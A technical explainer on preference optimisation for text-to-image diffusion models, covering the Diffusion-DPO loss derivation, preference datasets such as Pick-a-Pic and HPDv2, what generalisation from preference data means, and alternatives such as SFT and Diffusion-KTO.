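# Preference optimisation for diffusion models and generalisation from preference data

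## Diffusion models, preference data and four meanings of generalisation

Preference optimisation fine-tunes a generative model on comparisons. People choose between two outputs made for the same request, and training shifts the model towards outputs like those they chose. Researchers developed the method mainly with language models and have since applied it to text-to-image diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion. The survey *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) notes that the developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used it on the system's large base models. The motive is that a generator trained on captioned pictures from the web learns what such pictures look like, while users often want something else. *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (Lamba, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) lists wrong object counts, wrong colours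 and blurry output among the common faults.

Preference datasets contain few comparisons relative to the number of prompts a model will receive in use. A large public dataset holds the choices of thousands of people on tens of thousands of prompts. A model trained on these comparisons might learn a preference that carries over to new prompts and images, or it might only fit the pairs in the dataset. Researchers disagree about which happens, partly because they measure different things and call them all generalisation.

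### How a diffusion model learns and how a prompt steers it

Training damages pictures on purpose and has a neural network estimate the damage. The standard recipe comes from Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*. Take a clean image x₀, draw a noise level t at random between 1 and T, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size as the image, and mix the two:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

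The number ᾱₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises, on a fixed schedule. With the schedule that Ho and colleagues used, which has T = 1000 levels, the image enters the mixture at t = 500 with a weight of about 0.28, against 0.96 for the noise. At t = 1000 its weight is about 0.006. The network receives xₜ and t and predicts the noise; write its prediction as ε̂(xₜ, t). The loss is the average of

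‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t)‖²

over images, noise levels and draws of noise. This squared difference is the denoising error, and it is also the raw material of most preference losses for diffusion models.

To generate an image, the sampler reverses this process, starting from pure noise and working step by step towards a clean image. At each step, the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the sampler removes a scaled part of that prediction, then adds back a little fresh noise unless it is the last step. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song et al., 2025) describes this as refinement from coarse to fine, in which layout settles while the noise level is high and texture settles when it is low.

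The denoising error is related, but not identical, to the probability a model assigns to an image. Ho and colleagues derived their loss from a bound on the log-likelihood and then dropped the bound's weights, which reduced the emphasis on low noise levels. This greatly improved the pictures generated on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, but made the likelihood bound slightly worse. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones and is better when lower, fell from 13.51 to 3.17. Computing the exact probability of an image under a diffusion model also takes a lot of computation, so Diffusion-DPO, the main method in the later sections, uses denoising errors instead.

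The network also takes an encoding of the text prompt c as input, so that the picture follows the prompt, and its prediction becomes ε̂(xₜ, t, c). Stable Diffusion applies the same procedure to a compressed representation of the image, which saves computation.

Prompting alone tends to give weak adherence to the text, so nearly every text-to-image system adds classifier-free guidance (CFG), which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training the prompt is sometimes blank, so one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At sampling time the two predictions go into

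ε̃ = ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅) + γ · [ε̂(xₜ, t, c) − ε̂(xₜ, t, ∅)]

where ∅ is the blank prompt and γ is the guidance scale. At γ = 1 this is the ordinary prompted prediction. Above 1 it overshoots: if the network predicts 0.20 at some pixel without the prompt and 0.30 with it, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95. Ho and Salimans wrote the same rule with a weight w = γ − 1, so their zero means no guidance, while *Understanding Diffusion Models* (2022) and much later work put that point at 1. Stronger guidance ties the image more closely to the prompt at the cost of diversity, as *A Tutorial on Diffusion Theory* (2026) puts it.

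Guidance matters for preference training in two ways. First, if fine-tuning changes the prompted prediction but not the unprompted one, the sampler multiplies the change by γ. Second, preference data may partly reflect a taste for strongly guided images. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) reports that when users compared images from an early version of Stable Diffusion XL, they usually preferred those made at a guidance scale of 9 to those made at a scale of 3.

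### What the preference data contain

Most of the research uses Pick-a-Pic for training, a dataset that Kirstain and colleagues collected through a free web application. A user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then replaces the rejected image with a new one and asks again, until the user changes the prompt. Each choice yields a pair of images labelled as preferred and dispreferred. Because the preferred image stays on the screen, it can appear in several pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

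The second version of the dataset, Pick-a-Pic v2, has about 900,000 training pairs and 58,000 prompts, according to *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2025). *FestDPO* (2026), a paper on preference training for generators that need only a few sampling steps, gives 851,293 pairs and 58,960 prompts. The prompts are very unevenly represented. In the first version, 34.9 percent of the examples had a prompt that occurred more than 50 times, though such prompts made up only 4.7 percent of the distinct ones, according to *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023).

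The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 (a fine-tuned descendant of Stable Diffusion 1.5) and variants of Stable Diffusion XL. For training Stable Diffusion 1.5, these images are off-policy, meaning that the model being trained did not generate them. Many are also better than the images it would produce.

Kirstain and colleagues set aside 1,000 prompts, each from a different user, and kept one pair per prompt. They split these evenly into a validation set and a test set. No training pair shares a prompt with either set. But they did not exclude those users' other prompts from training, so the test set checks generalisation to new prompts more strictly than generalisation to new people.

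Wu and colleagues built the second Human Preference Dataset (HPDv2) by hiring 57 annotators to rank images from nine generators together with real photographs. It holds 798,090 choices over 433,760 images. (The second figure is given as a number of pairs in the paper's abstract, but as a number of images in its breakdown.) One annotator ranked each group of four images in the training set, which gives six comparisons per group. Ten annotators ranked each group in the test set. The team also used ChatGPT to remove style words such as "artstation" from user prompts.

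Its successor, HPDv3, introduced in *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025), has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons, and adds high-quality photographs and images from newer generators. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except for a portion taken from users' own selections on the image service Midjourney. To train their scoring model, Ma and colleagues kept only the annotated pairs on which confidence between annotators exceeded 95 percent. This gives clean labels but also removes many of the pairs on which tastes differ.

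### The Bradley–Terry model

To turn choices into something a model can learn, nearly all of this work assumes the Bradley–Terry model. Every image x has a score r(c, x) for prompt c, and the probability that a person prefers image A to image B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(c, A) − r(c, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Say A scores 2, B scores 1 and C scores 0. A and B differ by 1, so people should pick A over B about 73 percent of the time, and likewise B over C. A and C differ by 2, so people should pick A over C about 88 percent of the time. Adding 10 to every score changes nothing, because only the differences matter. A separate scoring model, usually called a reward model, learns its scores by minimising −log σ(r(c, preferred) − r(c, dispreferred)) over the labelled pairs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses the same formula but takes the score from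 the generator itself instead of a separate model.

The assumption constrains the strength of preferences as well as their order. In the example, if 73 percent of people pick A over B and 73 percent pick B over C, then 88 percent must pick A over C. If only 75 percent did, no set of scores would fit, however large the network that produced them, even though most people would still prefer A to B and B to C. *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures this misfit by summing the log-odds around triangles of responses. The sum is zero for every triangle exactly when preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model.

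### Base models, test prompts and scores

Most experiments start from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (SD1.5) or its larger successor, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL). Both are well behind newer systems. On the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, SDXL averages 8.20, compared with 10.55 for the best of eleven generators. Stable Diffusion 2.0, a close relative of SD1.5, averages −0.24. Almost any method has a lot of room to improve a base model that weak.

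Researchers then generate images for prompts absent from training. The usual sets are Pick-a-Pic's 500 test prompts, prompts from HPDv2 (the full benchmark has 3,200 in four styles, namely animation, concept art, painting and photo), and PartiPrompts (1,632 English prompts written to test particular abilities). Asking people to judge every image is expensive, so researchers usually use an automatic score instead. The table lists the common scores, with the accuracy Ma and colleagues report for each in predicting people's choices on Pick-a-Pic's test pairs.

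| Score | How it works | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PickScore | CLIP, fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic choices | 70.5 |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, fine-tuned on HPDv2 choices | 63.8 |
| HPSv3 | A vision-language model, fine-tuned on HPDv3 choices | 72.8 |
| ImageReward | BLIP, an image-and-text model, fine-tuned on 137,000 comparisons | 61.1 |
| CLIP | Match between image and text, with no preference training | 60.8 |
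| Aesthetic | Predicted visual appeal, regardless of the prompt | 56.8 |

Kirstain and colleagues devised a scoring rule for this test that gives half a point when only the user or only the predictor declares a tie. Random guessing scores 56.8 percent under this rule.

Most papers report the win rate as their main result, meaning the share of prompts on which the fine-tuned model's image scores higher than the base model's when both start from the same random noise. A win rate of 50% means no net change. Guidance stays on throughout; Kang and colleagues, for instance, used a scale of 7.5 for SD1.5 and 5.0 for SDXL.

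### Four things that generalisation can mean

One meaning of generalisation is ranking unseen pairs correctly. A fine-tuned diffusion model can be used to score images. An image's implicit reward is how much better the fine-tuned model denoises it than the reference model does. The reference model is a copy of the model, usually frozen before fine-tuning. The margin is the implicit reward of the preferred image minus that of the dispreferred one. A positive margin on a pair held out from training counts as a correct answer.

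Users care more about whether the model generates better images for prompts it has not seen, which win rates are meant to measure. A third meaning of generalisation is the absence of memorisation, a failure in which the model reproduces training images or near copies of them.

The fourth meaning is that the learned preference holds for other raters. Agreement between people is modest. When Kirstain and colleagues had friends and colleagues guess the choices of Pick-a-Pic users, their accuracy was 68.0 percent, lower than PickScore's. Agreement also varies with the pair being compared. Wu and colleagues report that HPDv2 annotators agreed on 93 percent of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and the much weaker GLIDE, but on only 65 percent of those between Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0. Pick-a-Pic's anonymous user identifiers make it possible to test generalisation for individual users.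 *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses them to fit separate preferences for the 631 users with the most pairs, holding out 50 pairs from each.

A model can easily generalise in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose a model can draw only three pictures for the prompt "a fox in the snow": a good fox, a fox with five legs, and a grey smear. It produces them 40, 40 and 20 percent of the time before fine-tuning, and 20, 5 and 75 percent of the time afterwards. The good fox has lost half its probability and the five-legged one seven-eighths, so relative to the reference the model now favours the good fox and ranks the pair correctly, even though most of its output is now smears. Wills and colleagues make the same point about DPO in general. Both members of a pair can lose probability while their ratio moves the right way, so accuracy on pairs does not establish better output.

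Suppose the third image is a vivid, richly lit fox instead of a smear, and people prefer it to the other two. Suppose also that the probabilities of the good fox, the five-legged fox and the vivid fox go from 45, 45 and 10 percent to 5, 5 and 90. The new model wins nearly every comparison with its former self. But the probabilities of the good fox and the five-legged fox have fallen by the same factor, so the margin between them is zero and the model does no better than chance on that pair. If the vivid fox is a near copy of a training image, the model has also failed on memorisation, which a win rate would not show. And if only the people who labelled the data like vivid colours, the improvement will not extend to other people.

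Kang and colleagues found that Diffusion-DPO can raise the PickScore of a model's images while its implicit reward ranks image pairs at about chance level. They tested the publicly released Diffusion-DPO version of SD1.5, and 78 percent of its images for Pick-a-Pic test prompts scored higher than the base model's. On 5,000 pairs from the validation set, its implicit reward was higher for the preferred image 48 percent of the time. For supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is ordinary denoising training on the preferred images alone, the corresponding figures were 80 percent and 51 percent. Their modified version of Diffusion-DPO reached 60 percent on the pairs, so chance-level ranking is not inevitable.

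There are three competing explanations for results like these. The first is that preference training teaches the model a general preference, since the loss is a standard method for predicting choices and should improve on unseen pairs as data accumulate. The second is that the model overfits, improving on the training pairs while getting worse elsewhere, or that training degrades it outright. The third is that most of the gain comes from imitating better images, and the comparisons add little.

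## How the Diffusion-DPO loss changes a model

Most of the evidence on these explanations comes from models trained with Diffusion-DPO or a variant of it. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace et al., 2023) introduced the method. For each training pair, the loss combines four denoising errors, those of the model being trained and of the reference model on each of the two images. The derivation shows how these errors come to stand in for a preference, and the drawbacks of using them this way.

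### From a reward to a loss on pairs

The starting point is the objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Training should raise the scores r(c, x) of the model's images while keeping the model close to the reference:

maximise E[r(c, x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

Here p is the model in training, p_ref is the reference model, and E is the average over prompts and the images that p generates for them. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of log[p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] over those images. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the reference.

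The best model for this objective has a closed form. Because the KL term is also an average over p's images, the objective for one prompt rearranges into

β log Z(c) − β · KL(p ‖ p*), where p*(x|c) = p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) / Z(c)

Z(c) is the sum of p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(c, x)/β) over all images x, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The first term does not depend on p, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when p equals p*. So the optimum is the reference model with each image's probability multiplied by exp(r(c, x)/β) and divided by Z(c).

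Suppose the reference model produces two images equally often, with scores of 1 and 0. With β = 1, the optimal model produces the better image 73 percent of the time. With β = 0.25 it does so 98 percent of the time, and with β = 4 only 56 percent. A small β increases reward but reduces diversity, and Lai and colleagues warn that it can also make training unstable and encourage over-optimisation.

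Rafailov and colleagues (2023), who devised DPO for language models, solved the formula for the score:

r(c, x) = β log[p*(x|c) / p_ref(x|c)] + β log Z(c)

The formula also works for a model that nobody has optimised. Put any model p in place of p*, and the right-hand side is a reward for which p would be the optimum. This is the implicit reward. Z(c) is impossible to compute, since it runs over every possible image, but it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so Z(c) cancels. With x_w for the preferred image and x_l for the dispreferred one, the result is the DPO loss:

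−log σ( β log[p(x_w|c) / p_ref(x_w|c)] − β log[p(x_l|c) / p_ref(x_l|c)] )

In the two-image example with β = 1, the two log ratios are 0.38 and −0.62. Their difference is 1, the same as the difference between the scores. Minimising the loss over labelled pairs therefore fits a reward and adjusts the generator in one operation, without generating any images during training.

### From image probabilities to denoising errors

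A language model gives the probability of a text as a product of the probabilities of its tokens. An image's probability under a diffusion model is harder to compute. The sampler passes through a path of images x_T, …, x₁ on its way to the clean image x₀, and many paths can end at the same x₀. The probability of x₀ is therefore the integral of p(x₀, x₁, …, x_T | c) over all T intermediate images, and T can be 1000. The likelihood can also be computed by treating generation as a differential equation and solving it. Lai and colleagues note that this also takes a lot of computation, and that gradients through a whole sampling run can vanish or explode.

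Wallace and colleagues therefore moved the problem from images to paths. They gave the reward to the whole path and applied the KL penalty to the probabilities of paths. The same algebra then yields an implicit reward of β log[p(path) / p_ref(path)]. A path's probability is a product over denoising steps, so this log ratio is a sum:

Σₜ log[p(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c) / p_ref(xₜ₋₁ | xₜ, c)]

The starting noise drops out because both models draw it from the same distribution. The path version of the objective has a small drawback in that it penalises differences between the models' paths even when they produce the same images and no user would see a difference.

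The datasets contain finished images but no paths. Scoring a finished image would require averaging the log ratio over the paths by which the model could have reached it. Nobody has a practical way to draw such paths, because the sampler runs from noise to image and has no way to end at a chosen image. Lai and colleagues list two further obstacles: the distribution of paths changes with every model update, and each path requires computing hundreds or thousands of step probabilities, for both images and both models.

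Diffusion-DPO uses forward noising instead. It adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training, and treats the noised versions as if they were the model's own intermediate images. This requires almost no computation. *Linear-DPO* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the full derivation with this replacement.

The resulting error can be written exactly. For any diffusion model, the log-probability of an image equals the likelihood bound that Ho and colleagues used plus a gap, which is the KL divergence from the forward-noised paths to the model's own paths to that image. With forward noising, the implicit reward becomes β times the difference between the trained and reference models' bounds, which leaves out the difference between their gaps. That difference is zero at the start of training, when the two models are identical, but it can grow as the trained model changes and the reference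 model stays fixed.

Several groups have tried to reduce this error. Kim, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision*, object that noised versions of a finished image are not the states the model passes through when it generates. They instead take their training targets from the predictions of a preferred and a dispreferred model, and report better results than with forward noising in controlled comparisons. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Inversion-DPO*, recover an approximate path by running a deterministic sampler backwards from the image. They report that training converges more than twice as fast, but their loss also has two terms instead of four, so better paths may not explain all of the speed-up. *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs* (2026) uses images whose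 starting noise was recorded and approximates only the states between that noise and the image, which reduces the error.

The mismatch varies with the noise level. *SIPO* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) divides the probability the model gives to a denoising step by the probability forward noising gives to it. In experiments with Stable Diffusion 1.5, this ratio rose with the noise level and fell below 0.9 only at t = 63 or lower, out of 1000. The two processes therefore disagree most at low noise levels, when the sampler fills in fine texture. A ratio near 1 at a single step does not guarantee that the processes agree overall, because small differences can compound over hundreds of steps.

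With forward noising in place, the loss is −log σ of an average over noise levels and noise draws. Computing that average for every pair would still require running both models at many noise levels. Because −log σ is convex, Jensen's inequality implies that moving the average outside the function gives an upper bound on the loss. Training can estimate this bound without bias from one random noise level per pair. The bound applies to the loss after the forward-noising substitution, not to the original path loss.

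The bound changes which models have a low loss. Suppose the margin is 6 at one noise level and 0 at another. The average margin is 3, and −log σ(3) is 0.049. The average of the two separate losses is 0.35, seven times as much, and nearly all of it comes from the level with no margin. A large margin at one noise level can therefore no longer make up for a missing margin at another. To have a low loss, the model must order the pair correctly at each noise level and for each draw of noise, even if the preference concerns only the layout or only the texture.

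A ratio of probabilities for a single step remains. Given the clean image and its noised version xₜ, forward noising implies a Gaussian distribution for xₜ₋₁, the same image at one noise level lower. Each model's denoising step is also a Gaussian, and the derivation assumes that all of them have the same spread. The KL divergence between two such Gaussians is proportional to the squared distance between their centres, and here the centres differ only because the predicted noise differs from the true noise. The distance therefore reduces to a denoising error. Define the change in denoising error relative to the reference model as

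d = ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε̂_ref(xₜ, t, c)‖²

with d_w for the preferred image and d_l for the dispreferred one. A negative d means that the model in training denoises the image better than the reference model does. The Diffusion-DPO loss is then the average over pairs, noise levels and noise draws of

−log σ( −βTω (d_w − d_l) )

The factor T appears because the loss uses one random noise level to estimate a sum over all T levels. The derivation gives the weight ω a specific value at each noise level, but in practice researchers set it to a constant. With the noise schedule of Ho and colleagues, the derived weight falls from about 0.5 at the lowest noise level to about 0.01 at the highest, so a constant weight shifts the emphasis towards high noise. The same simplification has this effect in ordinary diffusion training.

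Even so, the shift may be too small. Kang and colleagues divided the noise levels into ten bands and measured implicit rewards on 500 random validation pairs in each. The rewards were much smaller at high noise levels, where the sampler determines the layout, than at low ones. A preference about composition may therefore have less effect on the loss than an equally strong preference about detail.

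In *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Yang, Kim and colleagues (2024) give a shorter derivation of the same loss that doesn't use paths. They treat the model as if it went from a noised image to the clean one in a single step, with a Gaussian error around its guess. Putting the probability of that step into the DPO loss gives the same four denoising errors, multiplied by a factor that varies with the noise level. They approximate this factor as 1. Newer systems such as Stable Diffusion 3 use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel between image and noise rather than the noise itself. In *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues derive a loss of the same form for these models, with errors in the predicted direction in place of denoising errors.

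### What one training step does

Write e_w and e_l for the denoising errors of the model in training, and m for the margin, −βTω(d_w − d_l). The reference model's errors are constants, so they disappear from the gradient, and the chain rule gives

∇L = βTω · σ(−m) · (∇e_w − ∇e_l)

Gradient descent moves against this direction, which lowers the denoising error on the preferred image, as SFT would, and raises it on the dispreferred image. In *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues describe this update as a weighted form of SFT, with descent on the preferred image and ascent on the dispreferred one.

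The sigmoid factor σ(−m) is the probability that the Bradley–Terry model assigns to the wrong order, given the implicit rewards. It is close to 1 for pairs that the diffusion model ranks badly and close to 0 for pairs it ranks well. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs, noise levels and noise draws where the implicit reward disagrees with the label. Lai and colleagues also mention a simplified surrogate without the log-sigmoid. Its gradient lacks this factor, so a pair's weight does not shrink as its margin grows.

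At the first step the model is a copy of the reference model, so d_w, d_l and the margin are all zero, and the sigmoid factor is exactly ½ for every pair. The step therefore subtracts half of βTω · ∇e_w and adds half of βTω · ∇e_l. The weighting does not yet depend on how easy the pair is or on whether its dispreferred image is good or bad.

The weights on the two images stay equal afterwards. *Diffusion-SDPO* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the sigmoid factor multiplies both gradients equally, so for a single pair it changes the length of the step but not its direction. In a batch, it changes how much each pair contributes.

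The loss weights the errors on the two images equally, but their gradients can still differ in size, because the gradient of a squared error with respect to the model's prediction grows with the error. The gradient for the dispreferred image therefore grows as its error rises, while the gradient for the preferred image shrinks as its error falls. *Beyond Binary Preference* (2026) identifies this as a source of imbalance in a related loss. The effect is small at first. If the denoising error on the dispreferred image rises from 0.1000 to 0.1025, its gradient grows by only about 1 percent. The effect becomes important if training continues until the errors have changed by a large fraction.

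An example shows which changes to the model lower the loss. Suppose βTω = 2000 and each denoising error is averaged over the values that make up the image, so that a model that always predicted zero noise would have an error of about 1.

| Change in the model | d_w | d_l | Margin | Loss | Sigmoid factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (start of training) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| Better on preferred, worse on dispreferred | −0.0010 | +0.0005 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
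| Better on both | −0.0025 | −0.0010 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Worse on both | +0.0010 | +0.0025 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| Worse on preferred, better on dispreferred | +0.0005 | −0.0010 | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |

The three middle rows have the same loss and the same sigmoid factor. In one of them, the model has become worse at denoising the preferred image, yet the loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.049. Adding the same amount to d_w and d_l does not change the margin, as with Bradley–Terry scores. The reference model enters the loss only through d_w and d_l, so it does not prevent both errors from rising together, and critics of the method report that they do.

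The numbers in the table are also very small. A change of 0.0015 in the difference between two errors is enough to raise a predicted probability from 50 to 95 percent. This helps explain how a model can rank its training pairs confidently after changes that would be hard to see in any single denoising step.

When raters disagree about a pair, the loss is minimised at a finite margin. Suppose 70 percent of people prefer the first of two images, 30 percent prefer the second, and the data includes all their choices. The two labels push the margin in opposite directions, and their gradients cancel when the model gives the first image a 0.7 probability of being preferred. That corresponds to a margin of 0.85, or a difference in error changes of about 0.0004. Lai and colleagues show more generally that, for a reward model, minimising the logistic loss is equivalent to matching predicted win rates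 to observed ones. A pair with a single label has an observed win rate of 100 percent, which no finite margin can match, so on its own the pair keeps pushing the margin up throughout training, though ever more weakly.

### What β controls

In the original objective, β sets the penalty for departing from the reference model. In the loss, it converts a difference in denoising errors into a margin and also multiplies the gradient. Li and colleagues object in *Linear-DPO* that β therefore controls both how quickly a pair counts as settled and how large each update is. They give 2500 as a typical value of βTω when T = 1000, far above the values of β in language-model training, and say that researchers compensate by using learning rates as small as 10⁻⁸ and clipping large gradients.

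A larger β makes the gradient larger at the start of training, but the gradient also shrinks sooner as the model moves away from the reference. At the start, the sigmoid factor is ½, so the multiplier on the gradient is 1000 for βTω = 2000 and 250 for βTω = 500. When d_w − d_l reaches −0.0015, the margin for βTω = 2000 is 3 and the multiplier has dropped to 95. For βTω = 500, the margin is only 0.75 and the multiplier is still 160. Training with the smaller β therefore continues to change the model substantially until it is much further from the reference.

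This agrees with *SIPO*, in which Yang and colleagues report that larger values of β make the updates more conservative and smaller ones degrade the results. The initial difference in gradient size also matters less in practice than the formula suggests. Many of these experiments use the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so a constant multiplier largely cancels. The sigmoid factor does not cancel in the same way, because it declines during training and varies between pairs.

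Since β appears in the loss only in the product βTω, changing the weight ω at one noise level also changes the effective β there. Kang and colleagues stress this effect, and found that making ω too small at some noise levels weakens the constraint that keeps the model close to the reference model and can cause the model to degenerate. A constant ω converts error to margin at the same rate at every noise level, even though the errors change by different amounts at different levels.

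Researchers disagree about whether the sigmoid factor should fade at all. In a ranking problem, a model has little more to learn from a pair it already ranks correctly by a clear margin. Li and colleagues argue in *Linear-DPO* that image generation differs because refining detail takes many small updates over a long time, and that the fading factor makes training appear to converge too early. The corresponding factor in their own loss fades more gradually.

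### When shared content cancels

The gradient contains the difference ∇e_w − ∇e_l, so anything that contributes equally to both terms cancels. This is the main reason to expect a model to learn something from a comparison that it would not learn from the preferred image alone.

Suppose a preference pair contains two pictures of the same shop front, identical except that one sign reads "BAKERY" and the other "BAKREY". The squared error is a sum over positions in the image, so each picture's gradient splits into a part from the shop front and a part from the sign. If both pictures receive the same noise at the same noise level, their noised versions are identical everywhere outside the sign. The network then makes nearly the same prediction there, the two shop-front parts nearly cancel, and the update comes almost entirely from the letters. The cancellation is not exact because the network's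 prediction at one position can depend on other parts of the image. SFT on the correct picture would have trained the model on the whole scene, including the bricks, lighting and general style.

Reddy, Malhi and colleagues (2026), in *Di3PO*, built a dataset on this principle. They asked an image generator for two-panel pictures with the same background in both panels, a correctly spelled word in one and a misspelled version in the other. They split the panels into preferred and dispreferred images and used a multimodal model to check that the backgrounds matched. They report that SDXL made fewer spelling errors on 2,000 new prompts after training on 300 such pairs than after SFT on the preferred panels. The two training methods used the same preferred images but different losses, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement depends on the matching backgrounds.

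The argument depends on whether the two images share the same draw of noise, and published work differs on this. Reddy and colleagues say that standard implementations use one draw for both images, and Fu and colleagues do the same in their algorithm. The formulas in *Linear-DPO*, in *SIPO*, and in the filtering paper by Yang, Kim and colleagues use a separate draw for each image. The derivation permits either choice, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages whether or not the draws are shared.

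With separate draws, the noised shop fronts differ even though the clean ones match. Their gradients then cancel only on average over many draws, leaving a random remainder in each update. At the start of training, this remainder adds variance but no bias, because the sigmoid factor is ½ for every draw. Later the factor depends on the draw, so the gradients cancel only approximately, even on average. Lai and colleagues recommend a shared draw to reduce the variance. Sharing the draw should also tighten the Jensen bound, because the gap in that bound grows as the margin varies more between draws.

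A more serious limit is that people seldom compare two nearly identical images. The pairs in Pick-a-Pic usually differ in composition, background and lighting at once, and often come from different models. All of these differences affect the gradient. If someone rejected a portrait because of its hands, the update also moves the model away from that portrait's background and colours. Reddy and colleagues call this a credit assignment problem, since the label records which image won but not why.

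A large dataset can partly fix this. If blue backgrounds appear as often in preferred images as in dispreferred ones, their contributions tend to cancel across pairs, although not within any single pair. A feature that tends to accompany the preferred image does not cancel, whether or not it influenced anyone's choice. If one generator draws better hands and also makes more saturated pictures, the model learns saturation along with hands. That pattern holds throughout the dataset and may carry over to new prompts, even if it isn't what people preferred.

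Making the two images more alike removes these confounders, but it can create another difficulty. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two denoising errors. To a first approximation, as Fu and colleagues show, one small step lowers the error on the preferred image by an amount proportional to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The first term trains the model on the preferred image, and the second pushes it away from the dispreferred one. When the images are very similar, the two gradients point in nearly the same direction, and the second term can be larger than the first. *Temporal Concentration from Rollout Errors* (2026) argues that, for a version of the loss used with video models, the preferred sample can become less probable if the gradient for the dispreferred sample is larger.

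Suppose g_w has length 1, g_l has length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. The expression equals 1 − 1.08 = −0.08, so the error on the preferred image rises by 0.08 units. The error on the dispreferred image rises by 1.44 − 1.08 = 0.36 units. The gap between the two errors widens by 0.28 units in the intended direction, so the loss falls. This can happen at the first step, when the two images still have equal weight.

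## Other ways to train on preferred and dispreferred images

Diffusion-DPO pushes the model away from dispreferred images, which can make it worse at denoising the preferred ones. Other methods weaken that push, remove it, or apply it only during image generation. Some require preference pairs, while others work with any collection of images that people liked or disliked.

An image's implicit reward at one noise level is s = −βTω · d, where d is the change in its denoising error relative to the reference model. The margin in Diffusion-DPO is m = s_w − s_l.

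### Learning from single labelled images

Supervised fine-tuning minimises the average of ‖ε − ε̂(xₜ, t, c)‖² over the preferred images alone. It needs no pairs and no reference model. The model moves towards the distribution of the preferred images, which depends on both who made the images and which ones people chose.

Suppose both images in every pair come independently from the same source, and image x wins a fraction v(x) of its comparisons. Then x appears 2v(x) times as often among the preferred images as in the source. An image that wins 80 percent of the time becomes 1.6 times as common, and no image can become more than twice as common. Keeping only the preferred images therefore changes the mix of training images only mildly, and much of what the model learns from SFT is the general style and quality of the source. SFT should improve the model if the source is better than the model,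 even when the choices carry little information, but it can make the model worse if the source is worse, even when every choice is sensible.

A variant called conditional SFT also uses the dispreferred images. It adds "good image" or "bad image" to each prompt and trains on both sets with the same loss. The model learns what the "bad image" label means from the dispreferred images, but training does not push it away from them.

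Diffusion-KTO does push the model away from bad images, but without pairs. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, adapted it from Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method for language models. KTO borrows from prospect theory, in which people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point. Give each image a label y, which is +1 if people found it desirable and −1 if they did not. Training then does the following:

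maximise the average of U( y · (s − s₀) ), with U(z) = σ(z)

Diffusion-KTO trains on single images, so it cannot cancel the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt by subtracting the rewards of two images for the same prompt. Instead, it subtracts a reference point s₀, which is the same for every prompt in the batch. This reference point is an average implicit reward over unrelated images in the batch, or zero if that average is negative.

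The utility function U determines which images have the most influence, because its slope at z = y · (s − s₀) sets the weight of each image's gradient. A large negative z means the model's implicit reward conflicts strongly with the label.

| Utility | Weight at z = −3 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log σ(z), concave | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| −log σ(−z), convex | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
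| σ(z), used in Diffusion-KTO | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 |

Li and colleagues compared these shapes in a toy experiment with points on a plane, where desirable points clustered just above undesirable ones. The concave utility, which resembles Diffusion-DPO, pushed the model so far from the undesirable points that it missed the desirable ones too. The convex utility behaved like SFT, and the model still generated some undesirable points. The sigmoid's results fell between the two.

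The weights in the table help explain this. The concave utility gives most weight to images the model scores wrongly, including undesirable images with high implicit rewards. The convex utility gives those images little weight and keeps reinforcing desirable images that already score well. The sigmoid gives little weight to images at either extreme, which should limit the damage from mislabelled images but also leaves large genuine errors mostly uncorrected.

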